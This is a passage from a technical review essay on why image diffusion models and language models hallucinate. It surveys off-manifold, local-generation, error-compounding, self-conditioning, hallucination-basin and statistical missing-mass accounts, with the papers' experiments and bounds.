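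It is less clear that Intrinsic Quenching works by removing extra dimensions. On the grid, each cluster already fills both dimensions of the plane, so there are none to remove, but the method still cut hallucinations by more than half. Sobieski and colleagues explain this by showing that lowering their estimate also pushes samples towards peaks of the model's density. When they removed the exemption for images with a low estimate, nearly all the samples on the grid collapsed onto the cluster centres. This pull could also be what repairs hands, and it would help equally if the bad hands came from gaps between clusters.

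High LID could also be a consequence of the malformation. A hand with an extra finger can vary in more ways because it has one more finger to bend, just as an 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. Even a perfect model of six-fingered hands might therefore give them a higher LID than five-fingered ones. Separating cause from consequence would require comparing malformed hands with genuine hands that are equally complex.

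### Correct parts in a wrong whole

Image models often draw signs on which every letter is well formed but the words are nonsense. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to networks that generate each symbol almost independently of the others.

They measured this with the Local Dependency Ratio (LDR). For a chosen region of the image, such as one letter, they calculated how sensitive the network's output there is to each pixel of the noisy input. The LDR is the share of the total squared sensitivity that comes from pixels inside the region. If a digit is in the first quarter of an image and its squared sensitivities to the four quarters are 90, 4, 3 and 3, the LDR is 0.9. Equal dependence on all four quarters would give 0.25, and an LDR of 1 means that the rest of the image has no effect.

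In one experiment, the training images contained rows of brackets, always with an even number of left brackets and an even number of right ones. Placing brackets at random would satisfy this rule half the time. With rows of 16, the model soon drew clear brackets, but it followed the rule no more often than chance throughout training. With rows of eight, it eventually memorised training images, but about a quarter of its output still broke the rule.

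Another set of images had a handwritten digit in each corner, and the top two digits always had the same sum as the bottom two. Lu and colleagues left 200 of the 670 valid combinations out of training. Digits generated independently would satisfy the rule about 7% of the time. With a U-Net, a common type of image network, 20.6% of generated images satisfied it, and the LDR stayed above 0.75 throughout training. A transformer's LDR started high and then fell, while its accuracy rose to about 90%. But the transformer had mainly memorised combinations from the training set, and fewer than 0.5% of either network's images showed a valid combination from outside that set.

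Both networks could have used the whole image, so Lu and colleagues trace the problem to training rather than a restricted field of view. In a row of eight brackets, any seven determine the eighth, but any six of those seven reveal nothing about it. A network therefore gains nothing when it begins to use one other bracket, and training does not reinforce that change. They proved that training a simple two-layer network from small initial weights leads to an LDR close to 1. They also proved that if every output depends only on its own symbol, training will never change that.

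The proof requires any two symbols to be independent. The digits don't quite meet this condition, although Lu and colleagues say they do. Only one of the 670 combinations (0.15%) has two zeros in the top row, whereas independence would require 0.67%. Their results with correctly nested brackets fit the explanation better. The first bracket always opens and the last always closes, so single positions and pairs carry information. The U-Net's LDR fell as it learned this rule and produced valid rows.

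Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with common English words and Chinese characters. The models first produced blurs, then misspellings and characters with randomly combined components, and finally copies of the training images. There is less evidence from large models. For the prompt "A blackboard with formulas", the estimated LDR of FLUX1 fell from 0.93 to about 0.80 during generation, and that of Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 0.97 to 0.45. The researchers could not explain the second drop. A high LDR late in generation isn't necessarily a fault, because the layout is mostly settled by then and even a perfect model might need only nearby pixels.

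The bracket images also show that an image can be off-support without being a mode interpolation. If each left bracket is 1 and each right bracket is −1, a row of eight is a corner of an eight-dimensional cube. Rows that break the rule have zero probability, so they are outside the support. But a corner of a cube never lies on the straight line between two other corners, so a clean, invalid row can't be an interpolation as Aithal and colleagues defined it. Local generation would also explain the two complete squares in Simple Shapes.

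### Wrong scores that stay on the manifold

Every learned score contains errors, yet diffusion models don't produce mostly rubbish, so these errors can't always push samples away from the data. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025), in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data*, asked why. They used data lying on two crescent-shaped curves in a plane, for which they could calculate the score numerically, and added an error at every step. Even large errors mostly moved the samples along the crescents rather than off them. The samples stayed close to the curves but were distributed along them in the wrong proportions.

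For very small errors, they derive a formula for the change in the density. In simplified form, it is

change in density at x ≈ ε · ρ(x) · A(x)

where ε is the size of the error, ρ(x) is the correct density, and A(x) combines the effects of the errors along the path to x. If the correct density is zero, so is the change.

They explain the result with a condition called alignment. A small error during generation can grow in some directions and shrink in others. A model is aligned if the directions in which errors grow most, or shrink least, run along the data manifold. Errors that point away from the manifold then die out, because the score pulls strongly back towards it. Similarly, a knock to a marble rolling down a gutter changes where along the gutter it ends up, but the sides keep it in.

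On handwritten digits, changing an image in its most sensitive direction gave another recognisable digit, while changing it in the 100th most sensitive direction produced artifacts. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, adding errors to a trained model's score made no visible difference. However, Chandramoorthy and de Clercq judged the result by general appearance and a likelihood measure, which would miss many structural errors. Flow-matching models, which learn a different path from noise to data, were less aligned on the crescents, and more of their samples left the curves when the researchers added errors. The version with the best alignment was also the most robust. The proof shows that certain conditions are enough for alignment, but not that they are necessary or that most models meet them.

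These findings seem to contradict the experiments of Aithal and colleagues, in which errors in the score sent samples into gaps. But the errors differed in size and position. At 1.5, midway between two clusters, the correct density was about 10⁻²¹. Raising it to even 0.001 would require a factor ε · A(x) of about 10¹⁸, which is far too large for the small-error formula to apply. Smoothing had removed most of the force that should have pushed samples out of the gap. In the crescent experiment, the error was added to the correct score, whose pull towards the curves remained and becomes extremely strong as the noise disappears.

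The off-manifold account therefore needs an explanation of where the pull towards the data fails, because an imperfect score alone is not enough. Sobieski and colleagues offer one possible explanation. Their stretching factors and the sensitive directions in the alignment condition come from the same matrix, which describes how small changes in the starting noise affect the final image. A typical hand could be well aligned while a malformed one has an extra direction in which errors persist. Measuring alignment separately for good and malformed hands would test this directly.

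Errors along the manifold can matter too, like the surplus of six-fingered hands that no density threshold could catch.

### How novelty differs from hallucination

A generator is useful because it makes images that were not in its training set, but its hallucinations were not in the training set either. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain how one mechanism can produce both useful new images and hallucinations.

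A diffusion model that learned the exact score of its training set would only reproduce its training images. The training set is a finite collection of points, and adding noise turns each point into a bell curve. The exact score of the resulting mixture eventually pulls every sample onto one of the original images. The control experiment of Aithal and colleagues instead used the true score of the distribution behind the data, which allowed new samples within each cluster.

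Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The output at each pixel therefore depends only on a window around it, and the network treats a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. The researchers worked out the best score function that a network could have under these two limits. It produces a mosaic in which every pixel matches the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings, so different parts can come from different training images.

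In the theory's simplest example, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white. With a window of three by three pixels, the theory allows any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

The theory is unusually easy to test because it predicts individual images. When the theory and trained convolutional networks started from the same noise, the median r² between their outputs was at least 0.90 for the better-matching network on each of four datasets, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theory also predicted particular mistakes, including trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in generation, the networks' window was less than about five pixels wide, so nothing coordinated one trouser leg with another a short distance away.

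Mixing patches can produce a new combination of sleeve and collar, or a third sleeve. A shirt can have almost any collar, but whether it has the right number of sleeves depends on the whole image. Mixing patches is harmless where the data obey only local rules, and this is common enough that people build local models on purpose. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) links the success of such models to the local structure of real data.

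Many image models also have attention layers, which let distant parts of an image affect one another. On CIFAR-10, the patch theory still predicted the output of one such model with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. Kamb and Ganguli observed that the model often seemed to form a coherent object out of the predicted mosaic. Attention lets a model coordinate the parts of an image, but the results of Lu and colleagues show that models don't always learn to do so.

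Locality isn't a complete explanation of novelty either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, with three stages that shrink the image, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version with four stages mostly copied the training set, and one with two produced distorted faces. Reducing the network's capacity made the faces blurry, although each pixel still depended on an equally large window. Levine and Weiss conclude that a model succeeds only when its architecture's built-in biases suit the distribution it has to learn. They reject locality as a sufficient explanation, and also the statistics of the data, which were identical every time.

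Sobieski and colleagues suggest LID as a measure of creativity, with memorised images at the low end and hallucinations at the high end. This fits earlier work by Ross and colleagues, who found unusually low LID in memorised images. But if useful novelty lies in between, lowering LID should eventually remove some of it. In images of hands, Intrinsic Quenching lowered one measure of variety from 0.15 to 0.13, and the researchers could not tell whether the lost variety consisted only of malformed hands.

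No measure of distance from the training images can fully settle whether a new image is a hallucination, because the same training images are compatible with different rules. If the rule behind the black and white images is "every image has one colour", all the mixed patterns are hallucinations, but if it is "neighbouring pixels usually match", they are legitimate new images. The four-digit images are a rare case in which the researchers knew the rule and could count both outcomes. A new combination is useful novelty if its sums are equal and a hallucination if they are unequal. The U-Net produced a great many hallucinations and almost no useful new combinations.

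## Applying the off-manifold account to language models

With an image model, the image is clearly what leaves the data manifold, but with a language model it could be the text, the answer or the model's internal state. People who say that a chatbot has gone off the manifold don't always mean the same one, and the evidence for each is different.

### Text, answers and hidden states

In the simplest version, a model hallucinates when its output leaves the region of ordinary text. This describes some failures well, such as a reply that falls into a loop or becomes incoherent. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, said in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that a random string of characters in the prompt can be enough to throw a model off, and that on a prompt unlike anything in its training it will "spew complete nonsense". But hallucinations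 are fluent, and this version doesn't explain a false sentence like "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which is ordinary text.

In the second version, the answer leaves the region of answers that fit the prompt, even if it would be unremarkable in another context. This version works best for faithfulness errors. If a passage puts the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, a reader can use the passage alone to reject a bad summary, without knowing any geography. For a factual error, the region has to be the set of correct answers, and somebody has to know the facts to say which answers belong to it. LeCun also holds this version, and *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), retelling his argument, calls the region the "correct manifold".

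The third version is about hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token, one list per layer. The last layer's list determines the probabilities of the next token. A hidden state could be unlike any that arose in training even when the words are ordinary, so this version could in principle cover fluent falsehoods. *Why do LLMs hallucinate?*, an online explainer, uses the example of asking who won the made-up "Aldover Prize for physics" in 1947. The question is normal English, and any physicist's name would make a normal answer, but nothing in training connects the prize with anyone. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, calls this kind of failure a coverage gap, in which the prompt combines ideas in a way that training never did and the model ends up where its representations have no structure.

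### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

The best-known argument for the second version is about length. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each token has some probability e of stepping out of the smaller tree. If e is the same for every token and there is no way back, then for an answer of n tokens

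P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 500-token answer 0.7% of the time. LeCun concluded that models of this kind are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview. But constancy matters more. Let eₜ be the probability of an error at token t, given that every earlier token was right. Then

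P(no error in n tokens) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

holds exactly, whether or not the errors are independent. The probability collapses in LeCun's example because eₜ stays at 0.01 for ever. If it were 0.01 for the first 100 tokens and 0.0001 after that, an answer of 500 tokens would still be free of errors 35% of the time.

Measurements of real models have found that the error rate can rise or fall. On repetitive tasks with a single right answer, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy can drop abruptly, faster than LeCun's formula allows, typically after 10 to 300 items. The models could attend to far longer inputs, so limited context length was not the main cause.

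For AI agents working on multi-step tasks, the failure rate seems to fall as the task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, first proposed a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a human. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then succeed at half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord withdrew this proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because he concluded that the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Agents therefore succeed at long tasks more often than the half-life predicts. This may be because tasks vary in difficulty, and an agent that hasn't failed after an hour is more likely to be doing an easy one, rather than because agents become more reliable as they work.

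Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that LeCun's formula treats all tokens alike. In their model, only k "key" tokens, such as names and logical connectives, carry a serious risk of error:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non is the much lower error rate for all other tokens. The paper cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If those are the key tokens, a 500-token answer has 45 of them. With e_key at 0.01 and no errors in the other tokens, the answer is correct 64% of the time, compared with 0.7% if all 500 tokens had an error rate of 0.01.

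But a fixed share of 9% only slows the decay. A 5,000-token answer would have 450 key tokens and be correct about 1% of the time. To avoid exponential decay, k has to grow more slowly than the text or stop growing. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that even a book depends on a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible for some books, but they present it as a hypothesis and have not fitted the model to data.

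### Recovery and long tasks

LeCun's third assumption is that a model can't return to the correct tree after leaving it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still makes a similar assumption, that the model itself cannot roll back an early error. Ordinary generation can't delete a token, but a model that has written "Sydney" can go on to write "no, Canberra", and a reader would probably accept the answer.

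Miranda suggests replacing the one-way exit in LeCun's formula with a two-state chain, in which text that has left the manifold has some chance of returning at each step. Suppose that text on the manifold has a 1% chance of leaving at each token, and text off the manifold has a 9% chance of returning. The share of tokens on the manifold then settles at 90%, however long the text gets. Miranda proposes testing whether the chain or LeCun's formula fits real systems better, but reports no results. The chain also changes what counts as success. Under LeCun's formula, a text that strays and returns is a failure, which is the right standard if the reader needs every line to be correct.

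*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that miss errors in their own output but reliably fix the same errors when a prompt attributes them to somebody else. Adding the word "Wait" removed 89.3% of this blind spot, so the models could often recognise an error but had continued without correcting it. The paper's theory compares the effect of an error to a disturbance passing from token to token. On this theory, the blind spot appears when the disturbance doesn't die away, and a marker such as "Wait" has to be strong enough to interrupt it.

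The long tasks that models now complete are hard to reconcile with LeCun's conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In March 2026, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the time horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra had by then reached about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

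Suppose that a week-long task takes a model 500,000 tokens. To succeed half the time without ever recovering from an error, it could make a fatal mistake only about once in 720,000 tokens. Some of the progress may be due to error rates that low, because LeCun's formula fits any record if e is small enough. But METR judges tasks by the result, so an agent can write faulty code, watch it fail and fix it. Such recovery seems a more natural explanation than half a million tokens without a fatal mistake.

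The off-manifold account would also explain why progress is uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Failed tests can prompt a model to revise its code, but a poor research idea may produce no such signal. Training could also explain the gap, since developers can automatically reward correct code more easily than good judgment.

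None of this explains where e comes from. A model that answers "Sydney" errs at the first token that matters, before any error could accumulate. Drift can at most explain errors that become more common in long answers, but a theory of hallucination must also explain errors in short answers.

### Exposure bias and self-conditioning

Exposure bias is an older idea about how one error leads to another, from when researchers used neural text generators mainly for machine translation and similar tasks. In training, the network predicted each word of a human translation from the source sentence and the human's earlier words, a method called teacher forcing. When it translated on its own, it had to continue from its own earlier words. A wrong word could leave it with a partial sentence unlike any in its training data, making another mistake more likely. It might then produce fluent text that followed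 from its own earlier words but no longer reflected the source.

Arbuzov and colleagues credit the formal statement of the problem to Bengio and colleagues in 2015. That same year, Ranzato and colleagues proposed training models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, so that it would practise on its own output and learn to correct mistakes. Pretraining still uses teacher forcing, so the mismatch remains. This is one of the clearest claims that a language model leaves its training data, but it concerns the model's input. The half-finished sentence is out-of-distribution, and the model could still continue it correctly.

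In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a similar effect in modern models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models managed the first turn almost perfectly. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn.

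To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With an entirely correct history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the history, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

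Self-conditioning, in which a model that has made an error becomes more likely to make another, is clear evidence against independent errors. But it doesn't lower the probability of a correct answer under LeCun's formula, because it can only begin after the first error, when the answer already counts as wrong. It matters instead for whether a model can recover from an error.

Self-conditioning may not be a case of leaving the manifold either. The exposure-bias explanation would be that the model makes more mistakes because a history full of wrong sums is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues suggest instead that the model is doing what pretraining taught it to do, which is to continue a text in the most likely way. Careless arithmetic is probably followed by more careless arithmetic in the training text, so a model that imitates such text well should make mistakes too. If they are right, the model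 is still following the distribution of text, but in a part of it that contains errors. Imitation would also explain why larger models, which are better at picking up patterns from their context, are no less prone to self-conditioning.

Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. But Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show it, even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to imitate their context, or that the models may simply work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning doesn't refer back to earlier answers. In a related test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the error rate were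 constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. The task is very simple and the models date from 2025, but LeCun's formula with e = 0.01 would predict almost no successes at that length.

The geometric part of the paper by Arbuzov and colleagues contains a similar reversal. They describe the model's hidden state as moving along a manifold that the context determines. Most slips, such as an odd choice of synonym, leave it on that manifold. A mistake in a key token moves it to another manifold, and the text that follows agrees with the mistake. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for example, a model might add that visitors can see the parliament from the harbour. The text has moved from the right manifold to another one, where it is still fluent and consistent.

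### Hallucination basins

The most detailed theory about hidden states also places hallucinations in a stable region. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) borrow the idea of a basin of attraction, a region where whatever enters is drawn inward, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

The definition of a hallucination basin starts from a neutral reference state for each layer, which is the average hidden state over about 1,000 prompts that contain almost no information, such as "The" or "Hello". The basin is a ball around this reference state with two properties: a hidden state that enters the ball stays inside it in later layers, and every state inside produces the same predictions whatever the prompt was. The model therefore falls back on a generic answer.

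A layer is contractive if a hidden state's distance from the reference state after the layer is at most α times the distance before it, with α below 1. If several layers in a row are contractive, the distance shrinks geometrically. With α = 0.8, a state that starts at distance r is within 0.11r of the reference state after ten layers. Cherukuri and Varshney prove that a state can't escape from such a series of layers, which follows directly from the definition. Whether layers in real models are contractive is an empirical question, and for that part of the proof they assume they can choose conditions that make α less than 1. The trapping happens from layer to layer as the model processes a token, whereas LeCun's drift happens from one token to the next.

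They expected the geometry to depend on how many answers are valid. A factual question has one right answer, so hallucinated states should collapse into a single basin. A summary can take many forms, so its hallucinated states should stay spread out. Questions about popular misconceptions should have several competing basins. To test this, they measured whether each hidden state was nearer to the average of the factual examples or to the average of the hallucinated ones. The table shows how well this separated the two groups, given as the AUROC at the best layer for each model. HaluEval QA and MuSiQue contain factual questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions about misconceptions.

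| Model | HaluEval QA | MuSiQue | Summaries | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.57 | – | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.70 | – | – | 0.94 |

The four small models fit the expected pattern, but the two largest reverse it, with separation that is good on misconceptions and much worse on factual questions. Cherukuri and Varshney used only 1,000 examples for each of those tests, so the low figures are imprecise, but the high ones are well above the small models' best figures on TruthfulQA.

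The perfect scores on MuSiQue are also suspicious because Llama 3.2 1B reached 1.00 in its first layer, before the network had done much processing. The prompt template included the answer, and the labels came from the dataset, so the right and wrong answers may well have differed in superficial ways, such as length or wording.

On factual questions, the small models' hallucinated states were also more tightly bunched than their factual ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the variance of the factual states was 4.6 times that of the hallucinated states on HaluEval QA and 10 times on MuSiQue, but only 1.5 times on summaries. The tighter bunching agrees with the idea of a collapse, but the low ratio for summaries conflicts with the paper's theorem, which states that the ratio is at least C · log(|A| + 1), where |A| is the number of valid answers and C is a constant for the model. By that formula, the ratio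 should be very large for summaries, which have almost unlimited valid answers.

The theory and the experiments differ most in how they define the centre of the basin. In the theory it is the neutral reference state, but in the experiments it is the average of the hallucinated examples. The AUROC therefore measures whether two groups of examples have different averages. They could differ even if hallucinated states were never close to the neutral reference state.

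If basins exist, they are probably not off the manifold. The prompts that define the centre are short but ordinary, and the states around it are stable, unlike the gaps between clusters where samples from image models can end up. Averaging can produce a point off a surface, as the average of all the points on a circle is its centre, but Cherukuri and Varshney assume that a surface of valid states passes through the reference state. They prove that nearby disturbances pointing away from this surface die out, while those along it persist. This closely resembles the alignment condition that Chandramoorthy and de Clercq found for image models. In both cases, the errors that last are movements along the manifold.

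### Moving hidden states on purpose

Korun predicts that if a model's representations left the familiar region and entered a coverage gap, where no cluster is near, the output should be mainly erratic or nonsensical. Detailed and convincing falsehoods, which people usually call hallucinations, should come from wrong-well convergence, in which the model settles confidently into a dense cluster that doesn't fit the context. These errors therefore occur inside the structured region. The invented physics prize would be an awkward case for this prediction, because a model that names a physicist has written something fluent about a subject its training never covered.

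The evidence for this scheme is still indirect. Korun examined the fixed vectors that 11 older models, including BERT and GPT-2, assign to individual words, and found that the vectors form real clusters in every model. These clusters suggest that the scheme's regions exist, but Korun did not examine generated answers, so the study does not show what kind of text comes from each region.

Cherukuri and Varshney intervened in a model while it was generating text. They added a vector that pushed its hidden states towards the average of the hallucinated examples, and they report that the probability of hallucination rose. For comparison, they also pushed the states in a random direction and in a direction at right angles to the original vector. The random push comes closest to testing the off-manifold account, because in a space of a thousand or more dimensions a random direction almost certainly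 leads off any thin surface.

The measurement can't distinguish a fluent falsehood from gibberish. The "probability of hallucination" is the output of a classifier trained to tell hallucinated from factual examples by their hidden states. Pushing a state towards the hallucinated examples will raise that score even if the text stays true. The test also used only five prompts. The researchers used the same classifier when they pushed states the other way, towards the factual average, and reported fewer hallucinations. A proper test would move hidden states by known distances, along and away from the region that real text occupies, and have people judge whether the resulting text is coherent and whether it is true.

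### The manifold of true statements

Defenders of the off-manifold account can avoid many of these difficulties by saying that a hallucination leaves the region of true or meaningful statements, rather than the region of real text. *Why do LLMs hallucinate?* describes a paper that takes this approach, *Hallucination Is Normal*, by a writer called Flyxion. In Flyxion's account, meaningful states lie on a thin "manifold of lawful structure", and a step along it is explanation, while a step away from it is hallucination. The title is a pun on the mathematical sense of "normal", at right angles to a surface. According to Flyxion, a coherent system takes no step with any component in that direction.

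One objection to the off-manifold account is that it only renames falsehood. If the surface consists of true statements, every false statement is off it by definition, so being off the surface can't explain why a statement is false. LeCun's "set of correct answers" has the same weakness. In his argument, e is an error rate, and picturing a tree or a manifold adds nothing to the calculation. An explanation would need a way to find the surface without first sorting statements into true and false. Distance from the surface would then have to predict errors on subjects not used to find it.

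The off-manifold account seems unworkable when applied to the text itself. Inserting "not" makes almost any true sentence false, so almost every true sentence has a false counterpart with nearly the same wording. The text alone also can't determine whether a sentence is true, because a sentence can become false while its wording stays the same, as "The Australian parliament meets in Melbourne" did in 1927.

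Word vectors are not much better. Korun found that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" tend to share a cluster because they belong to the same subject. Opposites within a cluster had a cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1) of 0.65 to 0.75. Replacing a word with its opposite is an easy way to make a true sentence false, but it moves the word's vector only a short distance within a dense region. Korun states that these statistics describe the structure of the embeddings, "not truth".

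Hidden states are a better place to look, since they can reflect the meaning of a whole sentence in its context, and researchers have trained probes to search them for signs of truth. But even a successful probe might not support the off-manifold account. Suppose true statements lay on one side of a boundary and false statements on the other, with ordinary text equally common on both sides. A probe could then separate true statements from false ones, but a model that changed its answer for Australia's capital from "Canberra" to "Sydney" would cross the boundary without leaving the region where its hidden states normally lie.

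## The statistical account of error in well-fitted language models

Drifting away from correct text and entering a gap between hidden states are both failures during generation. On the statistical account, a language model can produce falsehoods without any such failure. Any finite sample of text leaves out many facts, and a model that has learned the distribution of text about as well as the sample allows will still write about those facts. This holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

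### Arbitrary facts and missing mass

Kalai and Vempala separate arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to pairs it has never seen. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. No rule predicts this, so a model that hasn't read it can't work it out. The model can still learn that people write such sentences, which helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write its own sentences will make false statements about what people ate.

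Birthdays are arbitrary too. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The missing mass is the probability that the next such statement from the same source gives the birthday of someone whose birthday isn't in the data. Alan Turing's estimate, now called the Good-Turing estimate, is the share of statements that appear exactly once, which is 20% here.

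This works because 200 of the 1,000 statements give a birthday that appears in none of the other 999. A statement picked at random from the data therefore has a 20% chance of being new to the rest, and the next statement should have about the same chance. According to a bound that Kalai and colleagues use, the estimate from 1,000 statements is within about 16 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, and one from a million statements is within about half a point.

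The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800 statements all concern the same 50 celebrities, then 200 of the 250 people in the data, or 80%, appear only once. The missing mass is still about 20%, because most statements are about the celebrities.

Missing mass can't explain why a model would name Sydney as the capital of Australia, because the right answer appears constantly in web text. That error needs another cause, such as the same mistake in the training data.

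### Kalai and Vempala's bound

Kalai and Vempala turned this idea into a lower bound on the rate of factual errors. They call any arbitrary, plausible claim a factoid, whether it is true or false, and make four main assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one factoid, and the model writes without a prompt.
- The training documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and all of them are true.
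- False factoids greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true, and all have the same expected probability of appearing in future text.

They also define calibration for factoids rather than tokens. If a model is calibrated, the factoids that it generates with a probability of one in a million each also have an average probability of one in a million in the true distribution, though some may be much more common and others may be false and never appear. Calibration for single words would be the wrong condition, because the older trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, met it naturally but wrote mostly gibberish.

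For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the Good-Turing estimate, F is the number of true factoids, H is the number of false ones and n is the number of training documents. The proof uses the fact that a calibrated model has to give the unseen factoids a total probability close to their true total, which is the missing mass. Nearly all of the unseen factoids are false and the true ones can't be identified from the data, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

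For factoids like the tuna sandwich, the possible combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber the real lunches, so the F/H term is negligible. With M at 20% and a million documents, a perfectly calibrated model would make false claims at least 19.3% of the time. But for birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so 300 · F/H is about 0.82 and the bound guarantees nothing.

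The bound can't be much higher in general, because calibration alone doesn't force a hallucination rate above M. Kalai and Vempala show this with a program that is calibrated, though it would be a very poor language model. It picks a random unseen factoid with probability M and otherwise repeats a random fact from its training data, so it hallucinates at a rate of no more than M.

The bound also gives different predictions for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunch are unique, about half of a calibrated model's claims about lunch should be false. References to books and articles usually appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, and a court imposed a $5,000 fine after two lawyers cited made-up cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to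 store so many references, which is a different explanation from missing mass. They also see no statistical reason for faithfulness errors, since the model can check its output against the source text.

### From judging text to generating it

The 2025 theorem of Kalai and colleagues allows prompts and covers more causes of error. It does this by comparing generating text with the apparently easier task of judging it. The judging task, called Is-It-Valid, is to tell valid responses from erroneous ones in a test with equal numbers of each. The valid responses come from the training distribution, which again contains no errors, and the erroneous ones are picked at random from all plausible errors for a prompt.

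Any language model can take this test. It accepts a response as valid if it gives the response a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem states that

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is its share of wrong judgments on the test. V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ is the difference between the total probability of all responses above the threshold under the model and their total probability under the training distribution. It is a weak form of miscalibration, measured at a single threshold.

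The proof treats accepted errors and rejected valid responses separately. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/E. That error makes up at most 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the model rejects valid responses, the training distribution puts some probability on responses below the threshold, and a model with a small δ must put nearly the same total there. Valid responses can account for at most V/E of that total, because each prompt has at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must go to errors.

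In this example, the questions ask for birthdays that never occur in the training data, where the answer to such questions is always a date. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 possible errors, so V/E is 2/364, or 0.0055. The table compares three models that each misclassify half of the test.

| Reply to every question | Error rate | δ | Lower bound from the theorem |
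|---|---|---|---|
| A random date, with all 365 equally likely | 99.7% | 0 | 99.5% |
| One arbitrary date for each person, with certainty | 99.7% | 0.997 | None |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 1 | None |

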